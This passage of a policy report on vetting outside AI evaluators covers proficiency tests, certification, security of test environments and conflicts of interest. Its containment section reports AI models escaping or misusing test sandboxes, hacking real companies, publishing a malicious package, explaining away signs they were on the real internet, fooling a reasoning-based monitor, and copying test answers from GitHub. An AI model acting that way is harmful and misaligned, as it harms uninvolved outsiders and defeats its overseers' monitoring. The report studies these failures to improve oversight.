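An evaluator could also find all 29 flaws by calling everything flawed, so the organiser has to mix in clean material and count false alarms. The flaws must differ from one another, because the calculation depends on each find being a separate piece of evidence, and an evaluator that spots one exploit will probably spot 28 slight variations on it.

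Training a separate model for each flaw would be expensive. Planting 29 exploits in a few hundred transcripts would cost far less, so proficiency tests make most sense at first for narrow skills such as detecting cheating. Passing such a test would not show whether the evaluator could elicit a dangerous capability.

Even a perfect score applies only to the kinds of flaws the organiser planted, and real flaws may be different. People who deliberately train a flaw into a model may leave clear traces in the training data. A real flaw might come from an interaction nobody planned, with no telltale document for an evaluator to find. Some real flaws could be easier to find, since the model in Anthropic's game had been trained to hide its objective and an accidental flaw might not be hidden. People also behave differently in a game because they know there is something to find, whereas an evaluator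 on an ordinary job may see nothing after a week and stop.

An organiser could make the test more realistic by using real flaws from older models, such as the exploits that METR's reviewers found in the GPT-5.4 runs. However, this would favour flaws that somebody has already found. The most important flaws may be those that every evaluator has missed so far, which no organiser can include in a test.

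### When institutes tested the same model

Where nobody knows the right answer, an organiser can give several evaluators the same task and compare their results. The 2024 pilot by the international network of government AI institutes came closest to this. The American, British and Singaporean institutes each tested the open model Llama 3.1 405B on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, and SQuAD 2.0, a reading test that includes unanswerable questions. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) reported these scores:

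| Institute | GSM8K, correct answers | SQuAD 2.0, F1 score (combines precision and recall) |
|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 89.9% at first, 96.2% after debugging | 77.5% |
| United Kingdom | 94.8% | 73.3% |
| United States | 96.4% | 82.7% |

The institutes compared their code and logs and traced the difference in maths scores to how their software extracted the answer from the model's output and to different limits on the length of its reasoning. After they corrected these problems, their scores were within two percentage points of one another. A real proficiency test would have counted the first scores, but the comparison otherwise worked much as one should, because it exposed a technical problem that an institute working alone could easily have missed.

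The reading scores are harder to interpret. The American institute asked the model to reason step by step and spent more time improving its prompts, and it got a score more than nine points higher than the British institute's. The institutes had varied their prompts deliberately, so the gap was not a mistake. An organiser who graded them by closeness to the middle score would have marked down the institute that got the most out of the model. In capability tests, the evaluator with an unusually high score may be the most skilled in the group.

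The pilot was also an easy test. The network acknowledged that the maths and reading benchmarks were probably saturated, meaning they no longer separated strong models from one another. The technical teams met every week during the pilot, so it was not blind.

The second exercise, described in *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026), tested two open models in ten languages for harms such as crime and breaches of privacy. It compared evaluators much less than the first, because Singapore ran all the tests and Australia and Japan each repeated only one language. It was more informative about marking. Human annotators disagreed with the automated judge on more than 5% of answers in six of the ten languages, and on 18.9% in Japanese. The most common disagreement was over answers that began with a warning and then gave harmful information,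 which the judge had accepted.

The humans did not provide a perfect answer key either. Vij and colleagues note that annotators sometimes changed their minds when they saw the same prompt again. The Canadian team found that a prompt about the copyright of T.S. Eliot's *The Waste Land* did not test for misuse under Canadian law, because the copyright there had expired in 2016. Designers of a proficiency test of marking would need to specify which country's law applies and have several markers agree on the answers beforehand.

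In the third exercise, the institutes tested AI agents. Human markers disagreed with one of the two automated judges on 15–36% of tasks and with the other on 23–41%, depending on the language. The humans could see the judges' verdicts while marking, which may have drawn them towards agreement, so the true rate of disagreement could be higher.

In the cybersecurity part, the British, Australian and EU bodies ran two open models with a common setup and then each varied different settings. That was a sensible way to study the settings, but it does not show which body was the better evaluator. The tasks also had faults. On one benchmark, a keyword search found signs of problems with the test environment in 13% of one model's failed attempts and 40% of the other's. In one task, the instructions misnamed a file, which caused four of ten attempts to fail. Seah and colleagues point out that the models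 could still have solved the affected tasks in other ways, though the faults may have lowered their scores. If an organiser used such tasks to grade evaluators, the grades would partly reflect the organiser's own mistakes.

### Is it too early to certify?

The AI Security Institute has expressed doubts about certifying AI models, but it still wanted outside evaluators to check companies' claims and point out weaknesses. They need to be competent to do that, so the institute's doubts are not an argument against certifying evaluators.

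The UK government's 2025 roadmap covers the whole AI assurance industry, which employs an estimated 12,500 people in Britain and extends far beyond frontier models. It weighs three options: certifying or registering individual professionals, certifying the processes that assurance firms use, and accrediting the firms themselves. The government chose to start with the professionals. It planned a consortium that would spend its first year on a voluntary code of ethics, a skills framework and a list of the information that assurance firms need from their clients. A professional certificate or register would come later, perhaps beginning with auditors, because auditing is one of the more mature parts of the industry. The government thought it might be premature to set up a regulated professional body straight away.

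The government gave several reasons for not starting by certifying processes. Certification can be slow and expensive for small firms, and under the Common Criteria, an international scheme for certifying the security of IT products, it took six months to a year on average. Assurance firms often adapt their methods to each client, and a certificate makes a method harder to update. The government also worried that certification could imply agreement on good practice where none exists. It thought accrediting firms was promising but held back by the small number of suitable standards. Thurnherr and colleagues favour accreditation more strongly and recommend it as one way for governments to build a market for good evaluations.

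By June 2026 the consortium had divided up the work. According to techUK's *DSIT's AI Assurance Roadmap Takes its Next Step*, BCS, the professional body for IT, leads on professionalisation, while the AI Security Institute and the National Physical Laboratory help lead work on innovation and measurement. BCS says in *Government launches roadmap to trusted third-party AI assurance* that its recommendations feature throughout the roadmap. It had already called for a register of AI assurance professionals and offers its own certificate, so it stands to gain from the decision to start with people.

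Starting with individuals is defensible for such a broad industry, since a skills framework would be useful even if it never led to a certificate. It suits frontier model evaluation less well, because the skills belong to a team and a certified engineer with a poor evaluation harness will still get a poor result.

For frontier evaluators, the case for certifying the method is stronger. A certifier could check that a team keeps the tasks it uses for elicitation separate from those it scores, logs every run, reads a sample of transcripts and reports how uncertain its results are. This would help because the differences between maths scores in the pilot came from settings that such a check could find. The institutes also discussed registering their plans before a test and agreeing how to report negative results. A certificate could require both without prescribing any particular test, which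 would partly address the government's worry about freezing a method too early.

A standard called AEF-1 already sets minimum conditions for an outside evaluation, including access to the model, time, computing power, freedom to choose the analysis and openness about the method. Adan and colleagues applied it to eight evaluations involving African evaluators and found that none documented that every condition was met for those evaluators. They doubt that many academic evaluations anywhere would do better. Some of the conditions depend on money and on the developer's cooperation, so a certifier would have to separate what an evaluator does badly from what it cannot afford or is not allowed to do.

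A certified method can still miss a dangerous capability if the people using it are poor at elicitation. A sensible certification would combine the method check with a proficiency test of one narrow skill, and the certificate would give the test's scope and date. For example, it could state that a named team found 29 of 29 planted exploits in transcripts from 2026 coding agents, with two false alarms in 100 clean transcripts. A regulator could use that result to choose someone to check coding agents for cheating, and would know to ask for a new test when the agents changed.

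## Security vetting of people, facilities and test environments

An evaluator could find 29 out of 29 planted exploits and still connect its test machines to the internet by mistake. Irregular, a well-funded commercial evaluator, did this in 2026, and AI models in its tests broke into the systems of unrelated companies. The main proposals for vetting evaluators predate the public reports of these incidents and deal mostly with theft and leaks.

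### What an evaluator could leak or let loose

A model's weights are the numbers it learned in training, and anyone with a copy can run the model without the developer's safeguards. In February 2023 Meta sent its LLaMA model to approved outside researchers, and someone then published the full model, including its weights, on the file-sharing network BitTorrent. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) gives this as an example of accidental exposure.

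Most evaluators use the model through an API, a connection that keeps the weights on the developer's servers, but they can still learn trade secrets. For example, a model's log-probabilities, its numerical scores for each possible next token, can reveal details of its size and architecture (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026, *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*). An evaluator that works for several developers may also unintentionally pass know-how from one to another. Test results can themselves be hazardous, since a transcript may contain a working method of bypassing a safety filter or information about a specific pathogen.

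A study by Hurel and colleagues for the British defence think tank RUSI drew on 39 experts and received financial support from Google. Its matrix rates most combinations of access type and risk type as high, medium or low. The ability to change a model's internals ranks as the most dangerous kind of access, and ordinary querying ranks among the least dangerous. Hurel and colleagues call the ratings indicative. They concentrate on human attackers and human mistakes, and largely leave aside harm that a model causes by its own actions. For access to tools and networks, the matrix lists no risk of accidental exposure or of someone using the model as a weapon. When RUSI published the study in May 2026, Anthropic's Claude models had already attacked outside systems during tests, but nobody had noticed.

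Charnock and colleagues sort access into three levels. At AL1, the evaluator sends prompts and reads the outputs. At AL2, the evaluator can also train the model further on its own data and see some internal numbers, such as log-probabilities. AL3 adds access to the model's inner workings and detailed information about how the developer built it. They want stronger safeguards for deeper access, which makes sense for preventing leaks. It makes less sense for preventing a model from attacking someone during a test, because AL1 already includes versions of the model without training to refuse harmful requests and lets the evaluator switch off the safety filters. An evaluator with AL1 access and a badly configured network could do more harm to outsiders than one that studies a model's internals on an isolated computer. Vetting therefore needs separate scales for what the evaluator can see and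 what the model can do during a test.

### Vetting the people

The lightest step is a background check on identity, past jobs and criminal record. The RUSI study includes security screening of staff among its controls, and Charnock and colleagues note that other industries use it routinely. Neither source specifies what should disqualify someone. A basic check probably costs a few hundred dollars at most, so even a twenty-person non-profit could afford to check everyone.

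The delay in getting a government clearance is a bigger burden than the expense. An organisation usually needs a government sponsor with a reason to share classified material, and the process can take months. A non-profit that hires a biologist for a six-week project might finish the project before she gets her clearance. Clearances make sense for tests that use classified information about weapons, but only for the people who handle that information. Requiring them for an ordinary coding test would exclude many good evaluators and prevent few leaks.

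Governments also vet by nationality. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals' access to its Mythos and Fable 5 models, according to IBTimes UK's *Reporters Debunk Anthropic Mythos NSA Breach Claims*. The US government also blocked Britain's AI Security Institute from getting early access to new models, and lifted the block in October.

The case for such rules is that a government can investigate and prosecute people at home more easily than abroad, and that a foreign state could use a model with strong hacking skills for its own attacks. But nationality is a poor guide to how well an evaluator protects what it sees. The British institute belongs to an allied government and has long experience of the work. OpenAI and Anthropic had earlier given it and its American counterpart several versions of their safety filters, along with design details,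 so that the institutes could look for weaknesses. The field is small, so blocking such an evaluator means losing tests that few others could run. A rule that covered only named capabilities and gave allied institutes a way to qualify would address the same fear and lose fewer of those tests.

Personnel checks are meant to catch people who might steal or sell secrets. They would not have prevented the 2026 incidents, which Irregular attributes to human oversight.

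### Vetting the organisation

The next step is to check how the organisation handles information. Certifiers for ISO/IEC 27001, the international standard for managing information security, examine whether an organisation knows what it has to protect, limits who can reach it, trains its staff and has a plan for breaches. The RUSI study proposes a compulsory assessment of an evaluator's "security posture" before the evaluator gets any access. It also says evaluators should have rules for storing, sending and deleting transcripts, and should remove departing staff's access. Charnock and colleagues also suggest accounts that expire automatically and a division of duties so that no single person controls everything.

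For a small organisation, a first ISO/IEC 27001 certificate typically costs tens of thousands of dollars, with further audits in later years. The staff time may be a greater burden. A full-time security engineer would make up 5% of the staff of a twenty-person non-profit and would not run evaluations. An evaluator can avoid some of this expense and work by using the developer's premises or servers, but then the developer can observe its methods. Tlaie and Farrell (2025), in *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations*, prefer on-site evaluation in principle but consider it unfeasible for now. For remote work, they recommend combining confidentiality agreements with technical protections such as secure enclaves (sealed areas of a computer in which an evaluator can work on a model without copying it).

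An ISO/IEC 27001 certificate, like one for AI management, covers an organisation's procedures and does not show that a particular test environment is sealed. The RUSI study leaves a similar gap because it assigns all the technical controls to the developer, and most of the procedural and contractual ones to developer and evaluator jointly. That division suits an evaluator that only queries a model on the developer's servers, but in 2026 machines in an evaluator's own test environment let models reach the internet.

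### Isolating the test environment

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a sealed test environment through a previously unknown vulnerability. Anthropic then searched 141,006 of its own cybersecurity test runs. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that in six of them, Claude models broke into the real systems of three organisations. All six were capture-the-flag exercises in Irregular's environments, which should have been offline. In four, the model attacked a real company whose domain matched the name of the fictional target. In another, a model published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems.

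The other developers' cases look similar. Meta said a misconfiguration by Irregular gave one of Meta's models internet access, according to Claims Journal's *Meta AI Model Hacks Another Company During Testing* (2026). Google also had a case involving Irregular. Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026) reports that an OpenAI model also compromised an outside organisation during one of Irregular's tests, and that Irregular stressed that this was not a "sandbox escape". That is true, but it hardly helps the firm's case, because the test environment was already open.

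Irregular was well funded. ComplexDiscovery's *Recent AI evaluation incidents expose gaps in containment configuration and evidence* says it raised $80 million in 2025 at a reported valuation of $450 million. Funding is therefore a poor sign of an evaluator's ability to contain a model. The incidents also show a danger in relying on a few approved evaluators, since one firm's mistakes affected several developers.

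Irregular was not the only one at fault. In the Anthropic cases, the two companies' accounts suggest this division:

| What went wrong | Irregular's part | Anthropic's part |
|---|---|---|
| Internet connection | Left it open in its test environment | Did not check every connection before the tests |
| Instructions to the model | Supplied a target that the model could confuse with a real company | Told the model it had no internet access and did not say which systems were off limits |
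| Monitoring | Missed the attacks in its logs | Usually reviewed only a sample of transcripts afterwards |
| Model behaviour | None | Had trained models that carried on despite signs that the systems were real |

Anthropic first described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than a failure of alignment. After a longer investigation, it withdrew its earlier claims about what the models had believed and concluded that the models had tended to explain away evidence that they were on the real internet. The developer is responsible for that behaviour. But evaluators test a model partly because nobody yet knows how it will behave, so a competent evaluator must plan for bad behaviour.

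A letter to Anthropic from the office of US Representative Casar also criticises the developer, arguing that nothing in Anthropic's account suggests its own systems would ever have caught the incidents, since the company began its review only after OpenAI's disclosure.

The two companies' accounts do not quite match. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* traces the issue to a single evaluation scenario, whereas Anthropic says each of its three incidents involved a different scenario. Irregular may mean only the case of the matching company name, which its account focuses on. METR has agreed to investigate, with access to transcripts and Anthropic's employees, and its findings should be more useful than either company's account of its own mistakes.

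Britain's AI Security Institute, by contrast, deliberately gave the models internet access for a cybersecurity test, and counted 19 unsanctioned actions in 122 runs. It said that the attempts were unsuccessful, that it had found no resulting harm and that no model had escaped its sandbox. The weakness was in controlling what the models did online. A vetting scheme has to examine those controls separately from the sandbox, because even a perfectly configured sandbox would not have stopped a model from misusing a connection it was allowed to use.

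Poor isolation can also make test results unreliable. According to the Greek outlet Infocom, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 bypassed a test environment's restrictions and copied the answers from the code-sharing site GitHub.

The lessons now appear in the conditions for testing Anthropic's pre-release models with reduced cyber safeguards. Under Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), cybersecurity tests run offline by default, with a connection only to the model itself. Before a test, the evaluator should:

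- confirm that the environment is sealed
- have the model try to break out, under close human supervision and without internet access
- check that the task has a solution, because a model that cannot reach its target may look for another one
- tell the model which targets and actions are allowed, and forbid internet access rather than claim that there is none

During the test, an automated monitor should follow the model's reasoning, actions and network traffic, and stop any run that goes out of bounds.

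Blocking outgoing traffic takes few resources, and Anthropic believes it would have prevented all of Anthropic's incidents. The checks take more, mainly time. Irregular says it usually has 48 to 72 hours to complete a set of tests. Spending one day trying to break its own sandbox would use a third to a half of an evaluator's time. Developers cannot reasonably demand these checks and keep the same deadlines.

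Live monitoring is the hardest part for a small team. Reading a sample of transcripts is not enough, because only six of the 141,006 runs were bad, or about one in 23,500. A reviewer who read 1,000 transcripts at random would have had about a 4% chance of finding a bad run, and would have had to read about 55,000 for a 95% chance. Automated monitors can read every transcript, but Irregular warns that most existing ones also flag the attacks the test is meant to include. In Anthropic's later trials, its live blocking monitors reliably caught the behaviour. But a monitor that relied on the models' written reasoning missed the worst case, because the model had written that the internet was simulated. Monitors should therefore also check where the traffic goes.

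How often a test needs internet access is disputed. Irregular argues that controlled access is sometimes critical, because real attackers use the internet and a test without it may underestimate the danger. In an October 2026 letter, scientists ask organisations that develop, run or test models with hacking abilities to disconnect those models from the internet by default. They also call for an international body to set containment standards. Infocom reports that the letter has 499 signatures, including those of the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio.

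Disconnecting the test environment is the better default, because the people harmed when a test goes wrong never agreed to take part. Irregular's point justifies some exceptions, but the evaluator should first have to show that it can stop a run in time. A small non-profit without a live monitor could still run offline tests and say in its report what those tests leave out. A regulator could check an evaluator's competence with a proficiency test, in which the evaluator gets a mock environment with one hidden route to the outside and has to find the route before starting the model.

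### Reporting an incident

Anthropic found the three incidents by 24 July and began notifying Irregular and the affected organisations on 27 July. The two organisations it could reach had not noticed the attacks. In August it found a fourth incident, unreported since January, in transcripts that its first search had missed.

The RUSI study recommends that contracts require evaluators to report breaches, and to tell the developer about any newly discovered dangerous capability within a set number of hours, though it does not suggest a number. Such contracts protect the developer, but an outside company whose database a model has copied is not a party to them. The evaluator and developer should therefore agree before the test who will warn outsiders, and how soon.

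An evaluator may also be slow to speak publicly about its clients. Irregular says it waited to publish its account until all the customers concerned had commented publicly, out of respect for their own processes. Some delay is sensible while a victim repairs its systems, but neither clients' wishes nor confidentiality terms should decide when a safety authority hears of an attack. The scientists' letter proposes that organisations report containment failures to the new international body and that the details become public later. This would let evaluators learn from one another's mistakes without immediately exposing the victims.

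For a small non-profit, the main costs are legal advice, storage for complete logs and someone on call while tests run. A non-profit of this size could not repeat Anthropic's second search, which covered about 481 million transcripts, but it could keep its own logs in a form that the developer or an investigator can search.

### What finance asks of penetration testers

Banks already pay outsiders to test their security by attacking their systems. Under CBEST, a Bank of England scheme for important financial firms, the testers come from companies accredited by CREST, an industry body, and the companies' key staff also hold personal certificates.

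The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act, known as DORA, puts its requirements in law. For advanced tests that imitate real attackers, outside testers must:

- be "of the highest suitability and reputability"
- have the technical and organisational ability, with specific expertise in threat intelligence and attack testing
- hold certification from an accreditation body in a member state, or follow a formal code of conduct or ethical framework
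- provide an independent assurance or audit report on how they manage the risks of the test, including the protection of the client's confidential information
- have full professional indemnity insurance, which also covers misconduct and negligence

AI evaluation could borrow the last two almost unchanged. An independent report on the risks of the test would have to cover the test environment, which a general security certificate may not cover. Insurance would give the owners of the 15 affected systems a better chance of compensation, and an insurer might refuse to cover an evaluator that never checks its network connections. The premium could be high for a non-profit, though, because insurers have little experience with such claims. Developers could pay for the cover, since they benefit from the test.

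DORA is an imperfect comparison because a bank consents to an attack on its own systems, and a human tester can call to ask whether a server is in scope. In the Anthropic incidents, the victims had not consented, and one model recognized that its target was real but assumed it was part of the exercise. The rules for AI evaluators therefore need to be stricter than DORA about containment, even if they require less paperwork.

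### Can vetting keep out critics?

A developer that disliked an evaluator's last report could declare its security inadequate, and a government could refuse clearances to the evaluator's staff and keep the reasons secret. Hurel and colleagues repeat a warning from earlier research that overly strict access rules could concentrate power and stifle critical research. The worry is more serious when developers write the rules themselves. Anthropic's rules for its testing partners seem sensible, but Anthropic presumably also decides who has met them.

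Neutral, published criteria could make it harder to misuse security vetting to exclude critics. This argument is most convincing for test environments, because an independent engineer can check whether a sandbox has a route to the internet. It also works fairly well for organisations if an outside certifier judges them, although the cost of certification could exclude small critics just as effectively as a hostile decision.

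The reply is much weaker for people. DORA's phrase "suitability and reputability" could cover almost any objection, and the American officials who distrusted evaluators with ties to effective altruism could have used such a phrase against them. Even a clear, public nationality rule can exclude a competent evaluator.

It therefore matters who applies the criteria. Tlaie and Farrell want national authorities, such as AI safety institutes, to certify or accredit evaluators. That would take the decision away from the developer, but a government may also want to exclude its critics. Evaluators who are refused would need written reasons, a chance to fix the problem and an appeal to someone outside the authority. The appeal would have to be very quick, because an evaluator with 10 days' notice of a release gains nothing from winning a month later. Where the reasons must stay secret, the authority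 could still publish how many evaluators it refused under each criterion, so that a long run of refusals for poor "reputability" would be visible.

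## Shares, past jobs and personal ties as conflicts of interest

A conflict of interest is any financial, career or personal interest that could bias an evaluator's judgement, whether or not it does. For example, a tester who has passed every security check may still own $2 million of shares in the developer whose model she is testing. If she reports a serious flaw and the share price falls by 5%, she loses $100,000. She may well report the flaw anyway, but the shares are still a conflict of interest because readers cannot tell from her report whether the money affected her, and she may not know herself.

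An evaluator with a stake in the result could bias it without falsifying anything. When METR had to decide how to score the runs in which GPT-5.6 Sol cheated, for example, someone with such a stake could have chosen the assumption that suited them in good faith.

### How each tie could bias a finding

An evaluator who owns shares in a developer gains or loses money as the share price moves, and options can magnify those gains and losses. An option to buy a share for $80 is worth about $20 when the share trades at $100, ignoring the chance of later price rises. If the share falls 5% to $95, the option is worth about $15, a loss of 25%. An evaluator with $2 million of these options would lose $500,000, compared with $100,000 for one with $2 million of shares. A disclosure form that covers only shares could therefore miss the larger conflict.

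Shares in a developer can bias an evaluator in either direction, depending on the finding. News of weak safeguards would probably lower the share price, but a report that a model is alarmingly capable might raise it, because customers pay for capability. An evaluator who owns shares in a rival has the opposite incentive, since they may gain from bad news about the developer.

A funder's shares affect the evaluator less directly. The evaluator's staff lose nothing when the share price falls, but the funder has less to give, and staff may worry about annoying the funder. Transluce's *Independence and Transparency Policy* reports that 32% of the non-profit's 2025 revenue came from the personal holdings of Anthropic employees and another 6% from those of OpenAI employees. Transluce might evaluate both companies. All of this money came as unrestricted donations, and Transluce refuses money that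 would give a funder editorial control. METR does not accept donations from employees of frontier AI companies, but its stated rule does not mention former employees, who may still own shares.

An evaluator who used to work for the developer may be loyal to her old colleagues or resent them. She may also share the developer's assumptions, such as believing that a safeguard works because everyone on her old team thought so. But she may know about weak points that an outsider would be unlikely to learn about from a briefing.

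An evaluator who hopes for a job at the developer has a reason to seem agreeable. According to the researcher Joe Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, METR's November 2026 assessment of Anthropic included an evaluator who was in talks with Anthropic about a job. METR disclosed the talks, but it answered "No" to the standard question about working for both organisations at once. That answer was accurate but did not reflect the conflict of interest created by the job talks.

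People also judge their own earlier work too kindly, or at least miss its gaps. A former employee who built a safety filter is a poor choice to test it, even if she has sold all her shares and wants to be fair. Organisations can have the same problem. METR prototyped an approach in which developers strengthen their safeguards as their models become more capable, and many developers now have policies based on it. When METR judges how well such a policy works, it is partly reviewing its own idea.

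Family ties usually combine a financial interest with affection. A husband's shares are in practice part of the household's wealth, and an evaluator may care more about his sister's career than about his own investments. Friendship is a milder conflict, since a harsh report may embarrass someone the evaluator sees socially. Bak-Coleman describes a hypothetical case in which an evaluator's sister owns shares in the developer and offers him a job during the evaluation. He argues that no specific question in the checklist for AEF-1, the standard for outside evaluations, would reveal this conflict.

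### Why these conflicts are common in this field

AI companies pay their staff partly in shares, and they employ many of the people who know how to test a frontier model. Barnes, METR's founder, has said that METR has to compete with the developers for staff because it needs people who keep up with frontier safety research. Infobae's *Quién está detrás de METR, la organización que Anthropic propone* (2026) notes that METR's team includes former employees of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

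Koivula and Tlaie point out that people who leave AI companies usually cannot sell their shares until some time has passed. If the company is private, there is also no stock exchange on which to sell them. A conscientious former employee may therefore want to get rid of her shares but be unable to.

The evaluators also have ties to one another. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, looked at the twelve members of the AI Evaluator Forum, the group behind AEF-1, and found the same names recurring on boards and elsewhere. One METR board member, for example, had been a founding adviser to Transluce. If evaluators review one another's work, a rule that covers only ties to developers would let them check their friends' reports.

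### The dispute over METR and Anthropic

On 12 September 2026, Amodei promised to place outside evaluators inside Anthropic and gave METR as his example. Two days later Kevin Bass (2026), who writes on Substack, posted on X what he called an audit of Anthropic's finances and asked Congress to investigate. Protos' *Viral report alleges Anthropic’s AI safety watchdog conflicted* reported that the post had nearly 5 million views. Protos had not verified the allegations.

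Bass argued that METR depends, through its funders, on Anthropic's share price. Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna, moved a stake in Anthropic into a non-profit vehicle in early 2025. Forbes later estimated that the stake was at most 0.8% of the company. A 0.8% stake would be worth about $7.7 billion at the $965 billion valuation from Anthropic's May 2026 funding round. Bass claimed that Good Ventures, the couple's foundation, holds the shares, that they make up most of its portfolio, and that it is the main funder of a network of organisations that includes METR. He concluded that METR "is on Anthropic's payroll".

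The size of the stake is plausible but uncertain. The $7.7 billion figure uses the upper limit of Forbes's estimate. Moskovitz confirmed that the shares exist and said they were "entirely in our foundation — no personal benefit". Good Ventures reported $10.1 billion of assets in its latest available tax filing but grouped its private investments under general headings, so Anthropic does not appear by name. If its other assets were still worth $10.1 billion, a $7.7 billion stake would make up somewhat less than half of the total, which is a large share but not the majority Bass described.

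The link between Good Ventures and METR is the weakest. METR's public list of supporters includes the Audacious Project, Schmidt Sciences, the Packard Foundation and the Pew Charitable Trusts, but not Good Ventures or Coefficient Giving, the grant-making organisation that works closely with it. But the list is incomplete, since METR also thanks "many others", and it includes pooled funds whose donors METR does not name. In 2022 Coefficient Giving, then called Open Philanthropy, did apparently recommend about $1.5 million in grants for the Alignment Research Center, where METR began as a team. That is about 2% of the $71 million in new commitments that METR announced in August 2026. Some of Moskovitz's money may still reach METR, but Bass has not shown that METR depends on it.

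Two days after Bass's post, SE Gyges made a better case in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (2026), because it starts from METR's own disclosure that "some METR staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies". METR also works in a shared research centre, Constellation, that hosts some of those employees. Gyges praised METR's candour but argued that METR would probably have to withdraw from assessing Anthropic if accountants' independence rules applied. He wrote that an accountant would generally have a conflict if she had lived with or dated the people she was auditing.

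The comparison is fair for a current romantic partner, whose job and investments are covered by American audit rules. It is less clearly fair for a former partner, a housemate or someone at the next desk. For those ties, the test is whether a reasonable investor who knew all the facts would doubt the auditor's objectivity. An accounting firm can also often resolve the conflict by keeping the person with the tie off the audit. METR would need enough people without close ties to do the same, and outsiders cannot tell from its disclosure whether it has them. Gyges also objected that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic can withdraw its access, and these objections would matter even if nobody at METR knew anyone at Anthropic.

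| Claim | Documented | Alleged or unknown |
|---|---|---|
| A funder owns a large stake in Anthropic | Moskovitz confirms that his foundation holds shares | The exact size, and the share of the foundation's portfolio |
| The funder supports METR | Apparently, grants in 2022 to METR's parent organisation | Any large or continuing support |
| Anthropic pays METR | METR uses free access and tokens from developers, and says it has taken no money from them | That METR is "on Anthropic's payroll" |
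| Personal ties link the two | METR acknowledges strong social ties and a shared workplace, and has hired former Anthropic staff | Who has which tie, and whether they worked on Anthropic assessments |
| METR goes easy on Anthropic | METR publicly criticised an Anthropic risk report in May 2026 | That any tie changed a finding |

Another personal tie concerns the funders. Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president and Dario Amodei's sister, is married to Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Coefficient Giving. The marriage is a good reason to ask what Coefficient Giving funds, but it does not connect Anthropic to METR unless there is also a financial link. Coefficient Giving's chief executive, Alexander Berger, replied that the Anthropic shares had not gone to his organisation.

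METR's published policies contradict the payroll claim. METR says it has never taken payment for an assessment that identifies a company, and it promises to reduce conflicts where possible and disclose the rest in its reports. Its record also counts against the charge of leniency. Four months before the dispute, METR (2026) published a review finding that a staff survey Anthropic had cited provided little evidence about the overall level of risk. The review also objected that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a negative one. A captured evaluator would have been unlikely to publish these criticisms, although one critical review cannot show how METR handles less clear-cut cases.

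The project went ahead despite the dispute, and in October six METR employees moved into Anthropic's offices. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* reports that Anthropic bars its evaluators from holding shares in the company, and that METR's embedded team keeps its work from METR colleagues who collaborate with Anthropic on other projects. These rules address financial conflicts and some possible leaks but do little about friendships. The arrangement will probably create new friendships, because Anthropic encourages its staff to treat the evaluators much like colleagues who work on alignment risks. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that some experts still doubt the evaluators' independence because the developers choose them.

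### Do such ties change findings?

Other fields offer fairly good evidence on financial ties and mixed evidence on future jobs. *Revisiting Financial Conflicts of Interest in FDA Advisory Committees* (Genevieve Pham-Kanter, 2014) found that experts with financial ties only to the company that made a new drug were more likely to vote for it than experts with no ties. Experts who also had ties to competitors showed no such bias. The ties were not randomly assigned, so some experts may have worked with a company because they already thought well of its drugs.

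Credit-rating analysts often leave to work for companies they have rated. *Revolving Doors on Wall Street* (Cornaggia, Cornaggia and Xia, 2016) found that analysts rated their future employers more favourably before they moved. However, *The Job Rating Game* (Kempf, 2020) found that investment banks tended to hire the more accurate analysts. The prospect of a good job can therefore encourage careful work in general but weaken it when analysts rate a future employer. This suggests a narrow rule that stops evaluators from assessing a company with which they are discussing a job, rather than a ban on ever working for a developer.

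Research on auditors who take jobs with their clients has had mixed results. *Former Audit Partners and Abnormal Accruals* (Menon and Williams, 2004) found signs of more aggressive accounting at companies that had hired a former partner of their audit firm as an officer or director. *The Auditor-to-Client Revolving Door and Earnings Management* (Geiger, North and O'Connell, 2005) found little evidence of a similar effect. Social ties have received less attention. *Do School Ties between Auditors and Client Executives Influence Audit Outcomes?* (Guan and colleagues, 2016), a study of Chinese companies, found that auditors were more likely to give a favourable opinion when they had attended the same university as the client's executives.

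None of this research tests the case that matters most for AI, in which someone judges a company they used to work for. An organiser could test this directly by giving all testers the same transcripts but showing the developer's name to only half of the testers. If former employees scored their old company's model higher only when they saw its name, the difference would be a fair measure of their bias. The organiser would have to remove other clues to the developer's identity, since people who helped build a model may recognise its style.

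### Five remedies, from disclosure to exclusion

**Disclosure** is the least burdensome remedy, but it works only if the form covers the relevant interests. The AEF-1 checklist covers whether evaluation staff currently work for the developer or a direct competitor. Bak-Coleman objects that this leaves out people who have just left, have recently finished a consulting job or have an offer pending. The journal PNAS asks its authors about interests from the previous 48 months. Adding the same question to the checklist would take one line, and evaluators have no good reason to refuse.

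Disclosure can also make bias worse. *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2005) reports experiments in which advisers gave more biased advice when the people they were advising knew about the conflict, and those people did not discount the advice enough. Few readers of a frontier model evaluation could work out how much to discount its findings either.

**Recusal** removes a person with a conflict of interest from the work. Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) excludes anyone with a financial interest in an organisation from that organisation's evaluation. Transluce recuses people with a "significant" interest, including one held through a spouse or dependant, but does not specify what amount is significant. Bak-Coleman cites a milder rule from two American heart associations, which let guideline panellists discuss,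 but not vote on, a recommendation that affects a competitor they have ties to.

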